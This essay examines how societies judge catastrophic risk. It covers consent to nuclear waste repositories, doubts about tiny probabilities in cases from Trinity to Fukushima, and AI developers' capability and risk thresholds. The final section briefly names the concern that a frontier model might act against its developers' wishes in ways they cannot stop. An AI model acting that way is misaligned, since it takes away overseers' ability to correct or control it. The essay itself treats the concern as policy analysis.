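The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Energy Department to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository, a set of tunnels deep underground where radioactive waste is buried permanently. By 1986 the department had narrowed the choice to three sites, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Texas and Washington had much more powerful representatives in Congress, and many Nevadans still call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill".

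Nevada had a veto, but Congress could override it by a simple majority. The governor used the veto in April 2002, and Congress overrode it by July. Nevada never accepted the 1987 law's offer of $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, in exchange for giving up its right to object.

Federal rules limited the most exposed neighbour's dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and the Energy Department calculated that doses from the repository would stay far below this. Nevada disputed the department's analysis of groundwater, volcanoes and earthquakes. The Obama administration moved to end the project in 2010, after the government had spent nearly $15 billion. Congress's auditors found that the department had cited no technical or safety problem, according to OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. In 2015 the NRC's staff concluded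 that the design met most of the requirements, although the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights.

Local leaders nearest the mountain were less hostile than the state. In 2012 the commissioners of Nye County, where the mountain is, told the Energy Department that they consented to host the repository.

Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the country's only repository site, but its licensing remains suspended. More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have accumulated elsewhere (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). In July 2026 the Energy Department announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which might host sites combining waste disposal with fuel factories and perhaps reactors. The department received 28 applications from 26 states (Pahrump Valley Times, *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*).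 A spokesperson acknowledged that the department expects Congress will have to change the law (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*).

A governor may support a site that the local community opposes. Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that West Virginia proposed a quarry near Harpers Ferry before telling residents or local officials. They objected, and the governor withdrew the state from consideration.

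### Eurajoki and Östhammar

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality an absolute veto. Posiva, the reactor owners' waste company, studied four possible sites for a repository, including the island of Olkiluoto in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. Eurajoki's official policy was to oppose a repository until the early 1990s. Posiva later agreed to lease an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly. The council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 in 2001.

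The government could then license the repository only if the nuclear regulator, STUK, gave a favourable opinion. In December 2025 STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explained why the ministry had extended the deadline for that opinion three times. Among other changes, Posiva had replaced the clay meant to help contain the waste, and it had not yet shown how well the new clay would work over tens of thousands of years.

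By August 2026 STUK was satisfied that the repository met the safety requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). The government granted the operating licence on 22 October, the first in the world for a repository of this kind. OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* reported that the licence runs until the end of 2070. Posiva expects to keep burying fuel into the 2120s, so it will need another licence. STUK still had to inspect the site before the first burial, and Deutschlandfunk's *Betriebsgenehmigung für unterirdisches Endlager für Atommüll* (2026) reported that Posiva had not set a start date.

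Swedish municipalities could also refuse, though the government could overrule them in exceptional cases if it found no other suitable site. The waste company SKB first looked for volunteers in the far north. In local referendums, 71 percent of voters in Storuman (1995) and 54 percent in Malå (1997) rejected further studies, and SKB left. It then concentrated on municipalities that had nuclear facilities or were close to them. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over Oskarshamn because Forsmark's rock was drier. Both municipalities had reactors, and in SKB's own polls about three-quarters or more of their residents supported a repository.

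Before SKB announced its choice, it agreed with both municipalities on local investment worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor. The municipality that did not get the repository would receive 75 percent of the benefit, because the other was expected to gain jobs from the repository itself. A council therefore had little reason to ignore doubts about safety to get the money.

In 2018 an environmental court told the government that SKB had not resolved doubts about whether its copper canisters would corrode, although the radiation safety authority supported the application. SKB supplied more evidence, and in October 2020 Östhammar's council voted 38–7 in favour of the repository. The government approved it in early 2022. taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* reports that construction began in 2025 and that some corrosion experts still fear leaks after as little as 100 years.

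This repository has room only for waste from Sweden's first 12 reactors. The country now wants more reactors, and European Pravda's *Швеція планує витратити майже $20 млрд на сховище ядерних відходів* (2026) reports that the government plans to set aside 183 billion kronor for another repository. A municipality will have to agree to host that one too.

### The Wolfenschiessen survey

Switzerland planned a repository for waste of lower radioactivity, such as filters and contaminated equipment, under the Wellenberg, a mountain in the canton of Nidwalden. In 1993 interviewers asked 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village at the site, whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8 percent said yes.

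The interviewers then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community, and repeated the question. The sum offered varied between about $2,200 and $6,500 per person a year. Support fell to 24.6 percent. People offered the largest sum were no more willing than those offered the smallest, and when the interviewers made a higher offer to everyone who had refused, only one person accepted.

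Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, argued that the offer of payment had replaced one of the villagers' motives for accepting the repository, whereas economists usually expect a payment to add to existing motives. Many villagers had regarded the repository as a national problem that somebody had to take on, and accepting it as a civic duty. Once they were offered money for their consent, duty no longer gave them a reason to agree, and the money was not enough to make up for that. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, also lists a second survey of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

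A large payment might also have made people think the repository was more dangerous than they had supposed. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6 percent saw a connection between the money and the risk, though people do not always know why they have changed their minds.

Vanberg, an economist at the University of Heidelberg, helped develop a theory in which people hold back for strategic reasons. A village that hesitates may get a better offer than one that shows it would agree without compensation. Holding back works best when the developer has few alternative sites, as with a repository that needs a particular kind of rock. Only one person accepted a higher offer, which is evidence against simple haggling, although the others may have been hoping for still more.

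The design is another reason for doubt. Everyone answered the question first without an offer of money and then with one, and no comparison group answered it twice without an offer. Some respondents may have taken the repetition as a hint that their first answer was naive. The offer was also hypothetical, and nobody had negotiated it.

Wolfenschiessen soon received a real offer of 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same, according to Année politique suisse. The village's share came to about 1,700 francs a year for each of its roughly 2,000 residents. In June 1994 the villagers voted for the agreement. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 percent voted to host the company that would build and run the repository.

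The villagers' vote is hard to reconcile with a general rule that money destroys consent. The village had negotiated the payment itself, and the money would go to the community's budget instead of to individuals, which may have made it feel less like a bribe. In a survey of Nevadans that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1990, offers of tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year did not significantly increase support for Yucca Mountain, but they did not halve it either, as the Swiss offer had. Together these results suggest that compensation is an unreliable way to win support, and that its effect depends on how it is offered.

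The canton also had to approve the repository, and in June 1995, 52.5 percent of its voters rejected it. In 2002 the developer asked only for permission to dig a test tunnel, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that 57.5 percent voted against it. The village was again in favour.

### What the successful sites had in common

Representatives or voters in all four communities that would have hosted the waste agreed to it at some point.

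| Site | Host community | Wider region | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki | Council in favour, 20–7, in 2000 | Had no veto | Licensed but not yet operating |
| Östhammar | Council in favour, 38–7, in 2020 | Had no veto | Under construction |
| Wellenberg | Voters in favour in 1994 | Canton refused in 1995 and 2002 | Abandoned |
| Yucca Mountain | County commissioners in favour in 2012 | State opposed it for decades | Licensing suspended |

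The Nordic projects may therefore have succeeded partly because the law required only the municipality's consent. In Britain in 2013, the borough council for the area around Sellafield wanted to continue a search for a repository site, but Cumbria County Council voted against it and the search there ended. A repository brings most of its jobs and taxes to one district, while the rest of the region gets more lorry traffic and perhaps a worse reputation for its farms and hotels.

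A veto still changes how a developer behaves. When Storuman and Malå refused, SKB went elsewhere, so later hosts had evidence that a refusal would count. Nevada officials could expect Congress to overrule any objection, so they had little to gain from discussing conditions. In Switzerland, new legislation ended the cantons' power to block a repository. In an advisory vote in February 2011, nearly 80 percent of Nidwalden's voters opposed one, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. The Fukushima accident came a month later, so it cannot explain the increase in opposition, but resentment at losing the veto may be only part of the reason.

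Both Nordic countries also had an authority that delayed the project. STUK kept the ministry waiting more than two years, and a Swedish court openly questioned the canisters. Such delays are expensive for the companies, but they give residents some evidence that a favourable opinion is not automatic. The permanent committee in Cambridge had a similar purpose.

Familiarity with the industry is a strong alternative to these explanations. Newswav's *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste* reports that many of the roughly 9,000 people in Eurajoki work at the power plant or the repository. Surveys before the Finnish decision found that about 60 percent of residents in the two candidate municipalities with reactors accepted a repository, but only a minority did in the two without reactors. In Sweden, the two municipalities that agreed to detailed investigations had reactors,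 while those that held referendums and refused had none.

But nuclear jobs do not fully explain the results. Wolfenschiessen had no reactor, and neither did Carlsbad, a potash-mining town in New Mexico whose leaders sought a repository for nuclear weapons waste. The repository opened in 1999. Nyköping in Sweden had a nuclear research centre but withdrew from the search in 2001. The veto and the jobs probably worked together, because a company that cannot force a community to accept waste has to find a willing one, and willing communities are usually near an existing plant.

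There are few cases, and nobody assigned vetoes or reactors to communities at random. The cases are enough to show that imposing a site on an unwilling state can fail even after decades of work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much each feature of the Nordic process contributed.

### People without a vote

Barbara Ackerman, the Cambridge councillor who steered the board's recommendations through the council, warned that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. If she was right, a ban would have moved the risk to people who had taken no part in the decision. Allowing the work also put such people at risk, because an infection that escaped from Harvard would not have stopped at the city boundary. Switzerland now plans its repository at Stadel, north of Zurich and close to the border with Germany, whose residents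 can comment but have no vote in a Swiss referendum.

Future generations cannot vote on any of these projects. The Swedish repository is meant to isolate its waste for about 100,000 years without maintenance. Supporters argue that leaving the waste on the surface would also impose a risk on later generations, who would have to guard and repackage it. This is a strong argument for burying the waste somewhere, but whether a particular site is good enough depends on the rock and canisters, not on how many of today's residents approve.

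Consent can also come too early. By the time Östhammar's council voted, nine years after SKB applied to build, councillors had read the regulator's findings and the court's objections. Eurajoki's council consented near the start of the process, so when STUK questioned the new clay 25 years later, the council could comment but no longer refuse.

A community that depends on a plant may find it hard to refuse at any stage. Voting against the repository could seem like voting against the employer that pays most of the local taxes, and a worker with doubts may keep quiet, as some of the Cumbrian farmers did about Sellafield. But people who work at a plant often know more than outsiders about how carefully its managers treat safety, so their support has some value. Asking how a society obtains consent, as Rayner and Cantor do, therefore also means asking what would happen to a town that said no.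 Sweden promised 75 percent of the benefit to whichever of the two municipalities did not get the repository, so that municipality would at least not lose everything.

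## Fukushima and the doubt about very small probabilities

Östhammar's councillors could read a court's doubts about the copper canisters before they voted, but hardly anyone outside the atomic bomb project knew in 1942 that its physicists were considering a far worse accident. At a meeting that year in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

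### Compton's three in a million

Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theory division, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. But when the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

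The case for safety did not depend on that measurement, because in a secret report of 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily. Very hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Even with their assumption, they found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature. The ratio of loss to production, which they called the "safety factor", was about 1.6 at its lowest, at a temperature far beyond what any bomb then planned could produce. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fused less easily than they had assumed.

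In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Nautilus, a science magazine, also gives Buck's figure as three in a million, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

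Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a number in the 1946 report. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In a 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that during the test he had worried only that the bomb would fail. Bethe had a physical argument that the catastrophe could not happen, but Compton's figure made it look as if someone had measured a small risk and decided to take it.

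### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose scientists had estimated deaths from a reactor accident for WASH-740, was preparing to start a collider that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Physicists replied that similar collisions had long occurred in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Physicists also argued that a star that absorbed a strangelet should explode, and astronomers see few such explosions. From this evidence, one group put the chance of catastrophe during the machine's ten years of operation below 1 in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

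Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives up to 60,000 for a second group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000. That group first described a weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

These were upper limits, so the true risk could have been zero. The second group also had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and considered those reasons sufficient. But nobody had decided beforehand how small the risk had to be. Kent calculated that a limit consistent with radiation protection policy would be about one in a quadrillion (a million billion) a year, even without counting the lives of future generations. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help debate such limits well before the experiment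 began.

The argument resumed in 2008 over a larger collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and this time most critics feared tiny black holes. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that such black holes would evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this evaporation. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how this reasoning came under attack and how CERN's next report relied on cosmic rays instead. In that report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, 2008) reasoned that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. A CERN committee called this work "proof" of safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the report's five authors, spoke of probabilities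 below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Replacing a weak argument with a better one makes the conclusion more secure, but it also shows that an argument can satisfy a laboratory's experts in 2003 and still need replacing by 2008.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such mistakes matter. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The total also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

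P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the sum is:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the one-in-a-billion estimate would hardly change the result.

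Experts may make errors more often than 1 time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

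Checking the arithmetic does not help when the model is wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. They had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their calculations, so the bomb released the energy of 15 million tonnes, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. If such collisions sometimes destroyed planets, only people on surviving planets could examine the evidence, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this point in 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running. After correcting for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

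An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own method was wrong. Someone who gave the method only a 10 percent chance of being right would still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

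Their method does not rule out every experiment, because scientists can add independent arguments for safety. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes. First, the black holes should decay quickly. Second, any that did not decay should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, which is very unlikely unless they share a mistake.

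The weakest number in the method is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used 1,000 expected deaths as an example of an acceptable limit and supposed that the collider's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. But the chance could be far lower than that, because even if the proof that black holes are harmless were flawed, several unproven ideas about nature would still have to be true for the collider to create a dangerous one.

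The method applies more directly to reactors. Engineers know that cores can melt, and analysts' mistakes often leave a real cause of melting out of the estimate. Suppose an assessment puts a reactor's core melt frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that it missed something that would raise the frequency to 1 in 1,000. The overall frequency is then about 1 in 9,000.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

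The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had underestimated the tsunami hazard that caused the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. When TEPCO got permission to build there in 1966, it assumed that no wave would exceed 3.1 metres, the height of a 1960 tsunami from Chile. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

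Other experts thought larger waves were possible. In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20 percent chance that a great tsunami-causing earthquake would strike somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast within 30 years. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 carried kilometres inland near Sendai, and traces of earlier waves roughly 1,000 years apart. In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO, based on the panel's forecast, gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted the forecast and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method. TEPCO told the regulator about the result on 7 March 2011.

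Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the backup generators started. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave about 14 metres high flooded generators and switchboards, many of them in basements. Only one of the site's 13 generators remained usable, and it served the two newest reactors, which were already shut down. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

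The Fukushima plant was not prepared for the accident. Downer (2013) reports in *Disowning Fukushima* that operators borrowed torches from nearby homes to read their gauges, and that the emergency plans did not mention cooling the cores with seawater.

A rough calculation could have shown how much the tsunami risk mattered. If a wave that floods the plant comes once in 1,000 years, and flooding melts the cores, then each reactor has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a core melt each year. Downer reports that a commonly cited estimate before 2011 was 1 in 100,000. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima, but its builders had chosen ground almost 15 metres high, and it shut down safely.

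Japanese judges later disagreed about whether TEPCO should have acted on the 2002 forecast. In 2022 a Tokyo court considered it reliable enough and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. A higher court overturned that judgment in 2025. The same year the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges.

More than 150,000 people left their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the government has attributed one worker's later death from cancer to radiation. Officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the evacuation and its hardships.

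### What Germany and Japan decided

In autumn 2010, the German government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest to close for three months and sought advice from two commissions. The Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, reported in May 2011 that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima Daiichi, though some older ones had little protection against aircraft crashes.

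Germany's Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had 17 members, including two bishops, a chemical company's chief executive, and the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Ortwin Renn, but no nuclear engineer. Some members held that nobody should weigh the harm from a major nuclear accident against its probability, while others were willing to compare reactors with other sources of electricity. All agreed that Germany should close its reactors within about ten years, because it could replace them with less dangerous sources. The commission argued that an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had made it harder to believe that one could not happen in Germany, though it did not claim that the reactors had become riskier.

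Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 in June 2011 to close the country's nuclear reactors, and the last three stopped in April 2023. Whether this made Germans safer depends on what replaced the reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that burning more coal and gas in their place caused about 1,100 deaths a year through air pollution. That estimate also relies on a model, but the harm from coal smoke has a much longer record than the risk of a German meltdown.

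Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by May 2012 all of them were idle or permanently closed. The government aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the plan. A new, more independent regulator required plants to prepare for larger tsunamis and keep backup power where a flood could not reach it. The first reactor restarted under these rules in August 2015.

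By early 2026, 15 reactors had restarted. The fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was TEPCO's first since the accident. The company started it on 21 January, shut it down a day later because of an alarm in the control rod system, and started it again in February. The governor had approved the restart even though, in a survey by the local prefecture a few months before the restart, about 60 percent of residents said the conditions for it were not in place and nearly 70 percent worried about TEPCO running the plant.

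In 2024 the new regulator also rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because its owner could not rule out an active fault underneath.

Japan had worse alternatives to nuclear power than Germany did. It imports almost all its oil, gas and coal, and has no power lines to its neighbours, while Germany had its own coal and could trade electricity across its borders. After both countries saw the same evidence that an official estimate could be badly wrong, Germany decided to stop relying on such estimates for reactors, while Japan chose to have different people redo them.

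### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

Critics also compared the official estimates with the actual number of accidents. Downer's article *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (The Ecologist, 2014) cites one estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years and another of one every 1,300 to 3,600. The figures depend on what counts as an accident. Downer contrasts them with the French manufacturer Areva's claim that its new EPR reactor would have one core damage accident in 1.6 million years. But the accident record comes from older designs, so it cannot refute a claim about a new one.

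A fairer test uses the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which Rasmussen's team calculated in 1975 for reactors of that time. The world's power reactors have now run for about that long, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted five cores.

Chance alone could produce more accidents than expected. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of any given number of events when they happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is one accident, there is a 37 percent chance of none, 37 percent of one, 18 percent of two, and 8 percent of three or more.

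| Assumed core melt frequency | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 percent |

The 8 percent is weak evidence against Rasmussen's team because they studied two American plants, while Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design. American reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the core-melt rate the team estimated, the chance of at least one in that time is about 22 percent, so the one melt is not surprising.

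Counting melted cores instead of accidents makes the estimate look much worse, because the chance of five or more is only 0.4 percent, but the calculation assumes independent events and a single wave led to three of the five meltdowns. In 2011, with about 14,500 reactor-years on record, the chance of three or more accidents was only 4 percent. That chance has since doubled because reactors have kept running without another accident.

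The record is stronger evidence against a worldwide average of only one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three accidents would be about one in a thousand.

### Accidents as exceptions

Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, shares Häfele's doubt that testing can establish such small rates. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, statisticians would need 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, equivalent to running 400 identical reactors for 750 years.

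*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) contrasts reactors with airliners. Downer does not think that tests or calculations can prove a new airliner safe enough either, but manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airliners fly so often that accidents soon reveal any mistakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) puts the number of commercial flights at about 100,000 a day.

Even a short record can show that an estimate is badly wrong. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would be about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers' rate.

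Downer also argues, in *Disowning Fukushima*, that experts explain reactor accidents in ways that protect every other estimate. They may say that the wave was larger than the plant's designers had to consider, that the faults were peculiar to Japan or to an old design, that people broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Each accident becomes an exception, and confidence in the calculations returns. Downer compares the public to Charlie Brown in the comic strip *Peanuts*, who keeps trusting Lucy to hold a football for him although she always pulls it away.

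Some of these explanations are true. A typical Western reactor could not have exploded as Chernobyl's did. But although the physical causes of the three accidents had little in common, each time the people responsible had left a known danger uncorrected. Operators at Davis-Besse had already mistaken a full pressurizer for a full reactor, engineers at Ignalina had noticed the fault in the control rods, and TEPCO had calculated a wave height of 15.7 metres. This could happen at a plant of any design, so analysts should allow for it even where these particular faults are absent.

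Downer also thinks confidence in low probabilities leads governments to neglect emergency planning. Before 2011 the NRC had guidelines for severe accidents, but training in them was voluntary.

### What engineers use the estimates for

Many engineers accept that the total is uncertain but reply that a risk assessment is still worth doing because it helps them find a plant's weak points and decide which to repair first. Downer himself reports that a joint meeting of NASA and the NRC in 2010 emphasised the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. American assessments had shown that a complete loss of mains and generator power, the kind of failure that occurred at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, was one of the most likely causes of a core melt. In 1988 the NRC therefore required every plant's operator to show that the plant could survive such a blackout for a set number of hours.

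This reply is convincing for hazards that analysts have included. Japanese assessments had concentrated on failures inside the plant, and in June 2011 the government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had not used the method effectively. If TEPCO had entered its own estimate of a 15.7-metre wave into a full assessment, the tsunami would probably have ranked as the plant's greatest danger. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground might have saved the cores.

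A ranking can still mislead when some estimates are much less certain than others. Engineers have records of thousands of pump starts, so they know how often pumps fail, but they may have to infer the frequency of a giant wave from a few layers of sand that past waves left behind. Suppose they estimate that pump failures would melt the core once in 50,000 years, give or take a factor of two. Their best estimate for a meltdown caused by a wave is once in 200,000 years, but the true figure could be once in 2,000. An engineer who ranks the two by their best estimates will repair the pumps first, although the wave may be a much greater danger.

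In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for cooling the fuel if the installed equipment failed. The industry also set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix with spare sets it can send to any plant. The equipment can help after a flood, a fire or something no analyst has listed, provided it survives the event and the crew can connect it in time.

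## How AI developers and laws set acceptable catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have almost no record of catastrophes to check their risk estimates against, while engineers who argued about reactors had at least a short accident record. The companies building the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, worry mainly that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack vital computer systems, or might act against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. In 2023 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published policies describing when a model would be too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk.

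### One model, three decisions

Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are stated model abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or stop a model's release. A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which an activity must not go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as what existing tools already permit. These three concepts can lead to different decisions about the same model.

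Suppose ten people a year try to make and release a pathogen that would kill at least 1,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Models already released by rival companies raise that to 3 in 100,000. A new model would raise it to 3.5 in 100,000, or to 3.2 if the company adds filters that block dangerous questions. Multiplying each figure by ten gives the yearly chance of a successful attack.

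| Models available to attackers | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 10 in 100,000 |
| Rivals' models | 30 in 100,000 |
| Rivals' models and the new one, with filters | 32 in 100,000 |
| Rivals' models and the new one, without filters | 35 in 100,000 |

The company's capability threshold requires filters on any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The new model can do this, so the company adds the filters before releasing it.

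Now suppose the company instead has a risk threshold that lets AI add no more than 10 in 100,000 to the yearly chance that existed before AI. Even with filters, the total would be 22 in 100,000 above that pre-AI level, so the company must hold the model back.

If the company applies the same limit to marginal risk, measured against rivals' models, it can release the new model without filters, because the unfiltered model adds a risk of only 5 in 100,000.

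The last approach has a reasonable argument in its favor. Holding the model back would still leave the yearly chance at 30 in 100,000, so the public would lose the model's benefits for a small gain in safety. But rivals can make the same argument. If five further models each added 9 in 100,000, all of them would pass, and together they would raise the yearly chance from 30 to 75 in 100,000.

The capability threshold has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't account for the number of would-be attackers. If that number rose from ten to 100, every figure in the table would be ten times higher, but the model's capability test result would stay the same.

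### The proposal for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed risk thresholds for AI developers in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They observed that companies had set limits on capabilities without saying what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company accepts some risk with every release, even if it hasn't quantified that risk.

They suggest that a company or regulator start with a limit on harm, trace how a model could cause that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the harm would exceed the limit. In the hypothetical case, a company that had started from the limit of 10 in 100,000 would have found that its rule about filters was too weak.

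Koessler and colleagues propose relying mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve, with risk thresholds informing release decisions but not determining them alone. This is because testers can measure whether a model explains a laboratory procedure correctly, but have much less evidence for estimating how many terrorists will use the answer.

Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to divide a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and ask a different assessor about each. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily adjust the answer to get a model approved.

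Regulators who copy a risk limit from another industry must still choose how strict it should be, because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Maritime regulators instead estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

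How much risk a limit allows also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. An AI company that set a separate limit for every route to a biological attack could meet each one and still allow a large total risk. A limit that covered only the next 12 months would leave out an attack that took three years to prepare.

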